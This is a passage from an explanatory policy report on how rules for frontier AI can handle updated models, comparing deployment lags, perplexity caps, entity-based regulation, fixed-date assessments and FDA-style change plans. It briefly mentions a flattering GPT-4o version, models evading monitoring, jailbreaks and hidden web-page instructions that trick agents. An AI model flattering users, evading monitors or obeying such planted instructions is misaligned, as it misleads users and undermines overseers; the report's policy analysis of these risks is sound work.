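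elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe two ways to define such a lag. Under one, a company may use only models that are at least a certain number of months old for AI research. Under the other, it may use newer models too, provided that they are no more capable than those it trained that many months ago. The capability version would let Alder's developer immediately use a cheaper model that was no better than last year's, but the developer would need a reliable way to compare them.

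### Perplexity as a yardstick

One such measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using it to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree not to cross a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later, in late November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up.

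Suppose a model reads four tokens, and the probabilities it had assigned to the tokens that actually came next were 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

loss = (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.693 + 1.386) / 4 ≈ 1.04

perplexity = e^1.04 ≈ 2.83

The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2.

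OpenAI has published its models' losses on a set of internal code that it keeps out of training. The table converts some of them.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

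Perplexity has advantages as a measure of whether a model is new. A developer can calculate it as soon as pre-training ends, before the model has done any research and regardless of what the company plans to call it. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which training compute doesn't measure. For example, the more efficient algorithms behind Alder's successor should lower its perplexity. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

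Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

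Developers can also shift the figure by changing the training process or the test's format, according to oaoage's summary of Kaplan's second objection. For instance, a developer could leave some code out of pre-training, stay within a limit measured on code, and teach the model to program afterwards.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he writes "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, a 2026 article in The Rupture Brief). The incentive would be strong because post-training would be the main way left to improve a model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress, if the trend among open-weight models also holds for closed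 ones.

One company's figures are also hard to compare with another's. Each company measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Companies could fix this by using the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would have to keep the shared text out of everyone's training data.

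Anthropic would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan also wants evaluators embedded in the companies, while neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. Kaplan's evidence is a good reason not to use perplexity as the only limit. It is a weaker argument against using a drop in loss as an early signal that a model needs testing, as long as another trigger covers gains from later training.

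### When would the clock start?

A waiting period depends on training ending on a particular day, but a developer may keep training a model for months, saving checkpoints and giving staff the latest one. The rules and proposals would work differently for such a model.

| Rule or proposal | What starts the clock or sets off the duty | Effect of continuous training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30 days to publish | Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | The clock may start late, because no deadline applies to the determination |
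| California's summaries | The calendar | None |
| OpenAI's reviews | A model moves to staff use or release | Improvements after the move may escape review |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | No obvious starting date |
| The proposed 60-to-90-day wait | The end of training for a much stronger model | No obvious starting date, and small steps may never count |
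| A limit on perplexity | The loss reaches an agreed level | Works during pre-training but not during reinforcement learning |

Suppose Alder's developer saves a checkpoint every week, and each scores half a point higher than the last on a capability index. Suppose also that "much stronger" means five points higher. No checkpoint will have to wait if the developer compares each one with the previous week's, but a new wait will begin after ten weeks if it compares each one with the last version that completed a wait.

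The developer must then decide what the wait covers. If one 60-day wait lets staff use every later checkpoint, they could soon be using versions that nobody held back for testing. If each checkpoint has its own 60-day wait, staff can still receive a new version every week, but it will always be about four points behind the newest.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule of this second kind. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. Staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Somebody would still have to judge what "substantially" meant,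 but a developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt would face a penalty.

The proposal would let the developer continue training a checkpoint during its wait. annawang argues that banning this would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and that progress in algorithms would build up and allow a sudden jump later. But a model can help train itself, for example by writing practice problems or grading answers, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was permitted training or prohibited research. Anthropic's 14-day promise raises a similar question because it covers only work on "future AI models". If the next checkpoint counts as the same model, as it would under the European Commission's definition, Anthropic could argue that the promise allows the model to help improve itself from the first day.

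## Could rules avoid having to define a new model?

Every rule described so far is hard to apply when somebody has to decide whether a model is new, or much stronger than the last one. Lawmakers could rely less on that decision by regulating the developer as a whole, requiring assessments on set dates, or approving certain kinds of change in advance, as American regulators already do for medical devices.

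### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules for large AI companies rather than for particular models. The rules would cover a developer that spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of advanced general AI. The figure is an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another or count only spending on compute.

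The developer would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or offering, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase its AI's capabilities or the risk of severe harm. These duties would apply whether the company called the result a new model, a changed model or a new system around an old one. The developer of the hypothetical Alder would cover the update, the distilled model, the agent product and the successor in the same report, even if it didn't release the successor.

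One argument for this approach is that some risks don't come from any single model. A company might hire a saboteur or fail to protect a secret algorithm. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Testing each model separately could miss the danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators approve individual products, but drugs take years to develop and don't change after they ship. There are also far fewer AI companies than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, while Maldonado cites a projection by the research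 group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

The duty to disclose major decisions shares some of the problem of defining a new model, because a developer could still call a large update minor. But a wrong judgment would matter less, since the next regular report would have to cover the update anyway.

### Which developers would the rules cover?

The definition of a model still helps decide who is covered. Under the sample text, spending counts only if it goes toward "advanced artificial intelligence models" meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. A company could argue that an expensive coding or robotics project doesn't qualify. That dispute would be about the kind of model rather than whether it was new.

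Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid that would apply the rules to any developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. California similarly combines a compute threshold with a revenue test for large developers. The hybrid would cover Alder's developer from the update onward. The developer's duties could then extend to the distilled model and the agent product, even though neither reaches the threshold. The developer could dispute the compute count for the update, but the successor, at 1.5×10^26 operations, would clearly exceed the threshold.

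A test based on spending might leave the same company out. The base release, update, distilled model and successor together took 2.57×10^26 FLOP to train. At Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of about $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, that training would cost about $257 million. Even if it all happened in one year, the company would also need to spend more than $743 million on salaries, data and experiments that year for the rules to apply.

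A state working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) shortly before the Carnegie proposal. The report called generic developer-level thresholds, such as those based on a company's overall size, "generally undesirable". It cited DeepSeek as a small company with a highly influential model, and noted that even OpenAI and Anthropic are small by some conventional measures, such as number of employees. Size thresholds could also cover large firms in other industries that are only exploring AI.

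Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids the problem with firms in other industries, because it counts only spending on AI. But it would still exempt a small developer that achieved with $300 million what its rivals did with $3 billion, however dangerous its models. A private company's budget is also hard to check from outside. The working group warns that if companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

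Commenting on a draft of the California report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) preferred thresholds based on compute to thresholds based on the developer. They would use compute as a first filter and then test capabilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think the largest developers would still need special rules, but for everyone else they "do not have any very good answer". They are less worried that a company would split its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators can already treat linked companies as one, and a split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

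Lawmakers could also decide which developers to cover based on what their AI can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it trails the best by a year or less across a wide range of benchmarks. A law that covered every company with such a system would include a rival with a cheap but capable model. It might also cover Alder's agent product, because the definition includes systems as well as models. But as with any definition based on capability, testing would be needed before anyone knew whether the law applied.

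### Assessing on fixed dates

If an assessment is due on a fixed date, nobody has to decide whether a change was large enough to require one. Anthropic's reports, due every three to six months, and the European code's six-month updates work partly this way.

Fixed assessment dates are especially useful when the risk changes but the model doesn't. Users may discover a new jailbreak, a way of getting a model to produce forbidden content. Attackers may hide instructions on a web page to trick an agent that reads it. A rule that applies only when the developer changes the model would not require a new assessment in either case.

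The main weakness is the time between reporting dates. If a company releases updates evenly through the year and reports every six months, an update will be in use for three months on average before a report covers it. Some updates may never appear in a report. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, was in use for only a few days in April 2025. A company that reported only on the models in use on January 1 and July 1 would have left that version out. The company could instead report on every version used since the last date, but the report would still come too late for people who had already used a faulty one.

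Shorter intervals would help, but Anthropic found that a three-month cycle led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It therefore makes more sense to combine a fixed date with a separate trigger for large changes, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do.

A report published on time can still be wrong. GovAI pointed out in March 2026 that Anthropic's policy required outside review of a report only if the model was "highly capable" and the company had significantly redacted the report. GovAI considered "highly capable" a very high bar, and wrote that in other cases Anthropic would be assessing its own work.

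### Assessing a family of models together

Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models, but they leave open how this would work.

Arnold and Bernardo distinguish documentation requirements from rules meant to prevent a particular use or risk. If several similar models would need nearly identical documents, the law can require them for just one model. But a rule meant to prevent a use or risk may have to apply to fine-tunes and distilled models too, or developers and users could get around it by switching to another version.

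An assessment of the whole family can miss one unsafe version. Suppose there are ten versions of Alder. Nine refuse 98% of dangerous requests, but the tenth, which the developer fine-tuned for customer service, refuses only 60%. The average is 94.2%, which might look acceptable, but it is a poor measure of the danger because an attacker can choose the weakest version. If testers pick two versions at random, they have a one-in-five chance of including the tenth. Testing only the most capable version would also miss the problem, unless that version is the one with weak safeguards.

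The developer could run quick automated tests on all ten versions, then fully test the most capable one and any that stood out. This would still save a lot of work, but it would miss a fault that the quick tests didn't measure. Somebody would also have to decide which models belonged to the family. A family defined as everything from one pre-training run, for example, would include Alder's update but not the distilled model.

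### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices also need to update their products. Under American law, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress let manufacturers seek approval for planned changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out how to do this for devices that use AI:

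1. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make.
2. It writes a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, which includes the results a changed device must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
5. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan.

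A plan can cover changes that engineers make and changes that the software makes automatically as it learns. The FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

For example, a device that looks for fractures in X-rays might have an authorized plan that lets the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 92% of fractures and correctly clears at least 90% of healthy bones.

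| Change | Fractures found | Healthy bones cleared | Can the manufacturer use the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on images from a new scanner | 94% | 91% | Yes |
| Retraining on images from another scanner | 96% | 87% | No, because it raises too many false alarms |
| Adding a search for bone tumors | 94% | 91% | No, because the plan doesn't include this change |

The manufacturer only has to show that the change is in the plan and that the retrained device passed the tests, so nobody has to decide whether the device is new.

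The U.S. Code contains two protections. The FDA may approve a plan for changes only if the device is safe and effective without them, so a manufacturer can't sell a poor device on the promise of improving it. Also, some manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has such a plan, they must compare the new one with the version the FDA authorized before any planned changes, so a series of small changes can't move the baseline. The European code of practice has no such rule for models that developers claim are "similarly safe" to an earlier one.

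### Foreseen changes under the AI Act

The EU AI Act treats planned changes similarly, but for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, rather than for general-purpose models. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must establish through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, examines what happens when somebody later changes the system. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The changed system then counts as new and needs another assessment. Under EU product guidance, the provider need not repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk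 rules until late 2027 or 2028, so there is little experience of applying the definition.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyzes video. If the first assessment did not cover these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

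- The retailer uses the system for all its jobs, not just entry-level ones.
- It regularly retrains the system on the past twelve months of applications.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cutoff for the shortlist.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one.

For the last change, whether a vendor needs a new assessment depends partly on whether it planned for the upgrade in its original one. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a "strategic choice". A vendor has an obvious reason to make it broad, and a plan to "update the underlying model to improve accuracy" could cover almost anything. A reviewer would have to insist on limits, such as a maximum change in how often the system selects candidates from different groups.

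Even a precise plan can leave out an update's effects on other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk from surgery and another to warn nurses when a patient is getting worse. The warning system uses the risk estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The vendor of the first system makes a planned update that improves the risk estimates for elderly patients.

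Suppose the update lowers one patient's score from 12% to 9%, and the warning system uses its most sensitive setting only for scores above 10%. The patient now gets a less sensitive alarm, although nobody has changed the warning system or tested it with the new scores. The first vendor may have followed its plan exactly. An update to a general-purpose model could cause the same problem in many more products, because other companies build their products on it.

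CERRE wants to exclude routine updates from the definition so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. To prevent abuse, it suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. Several companies with an interest in a lenient rule, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the research series, but CERRE says the author alone is responsible for the conclusions.

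### Could Alder have a change plan?

The X-ray device has one intended use, whereas Alder might translate novels, screen job applicants or look for flaws in software. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no assessed purpose to compare a change against. For example, if a company gives all its employees a general assistant, personnel staff may start using it to compare candidates, although nobody decided to introduce a hiring tool. An agent might also take on such work by itself as part of a larger task.

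A plan for Alder could instead specify what must not get worse. It might allow further post-training as long as the model stayed below a set score for hacking, refused at least 98% of dangerous requests and showed no increase in deception. This would allow an update that only improved translation but not one that made Alder much better at breaking into networks. European model reports already list conditions that would invalidate a developer's safety argument, but a regulator doesn't have to approve that list in advance.

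Such a plan would depend on good tests. The maker of the X-ray device can collect images with known diagnoses and count the errors. There is no comparable sample of everything people might ask Alder to do, and a plan written before the GPT-4o update would probably not have included a test for flattery. Advance approval therefore suits limited changes with fairly predictable effects, such as storing the weights at lower precision, much better than it suits a large reinforcement learning run, which may be intended to give the model new abilities.

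The plan would also need a reviewer who could reject it. The FDA can refuse to authorize a device, but neither the EU nor California requires a regulator's approval before a company releases a frontier model. In 2026, Lawfare reported that the executive branch was considering a self-regulatory organization for AI. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, who could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

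Such an organization could use its members' technical knowledge to review change plans, but critics fear that the industry would control it. Every member would benefit if the organization accepted broad plans, so the supervising agency would need enough experts to check the plans itself.
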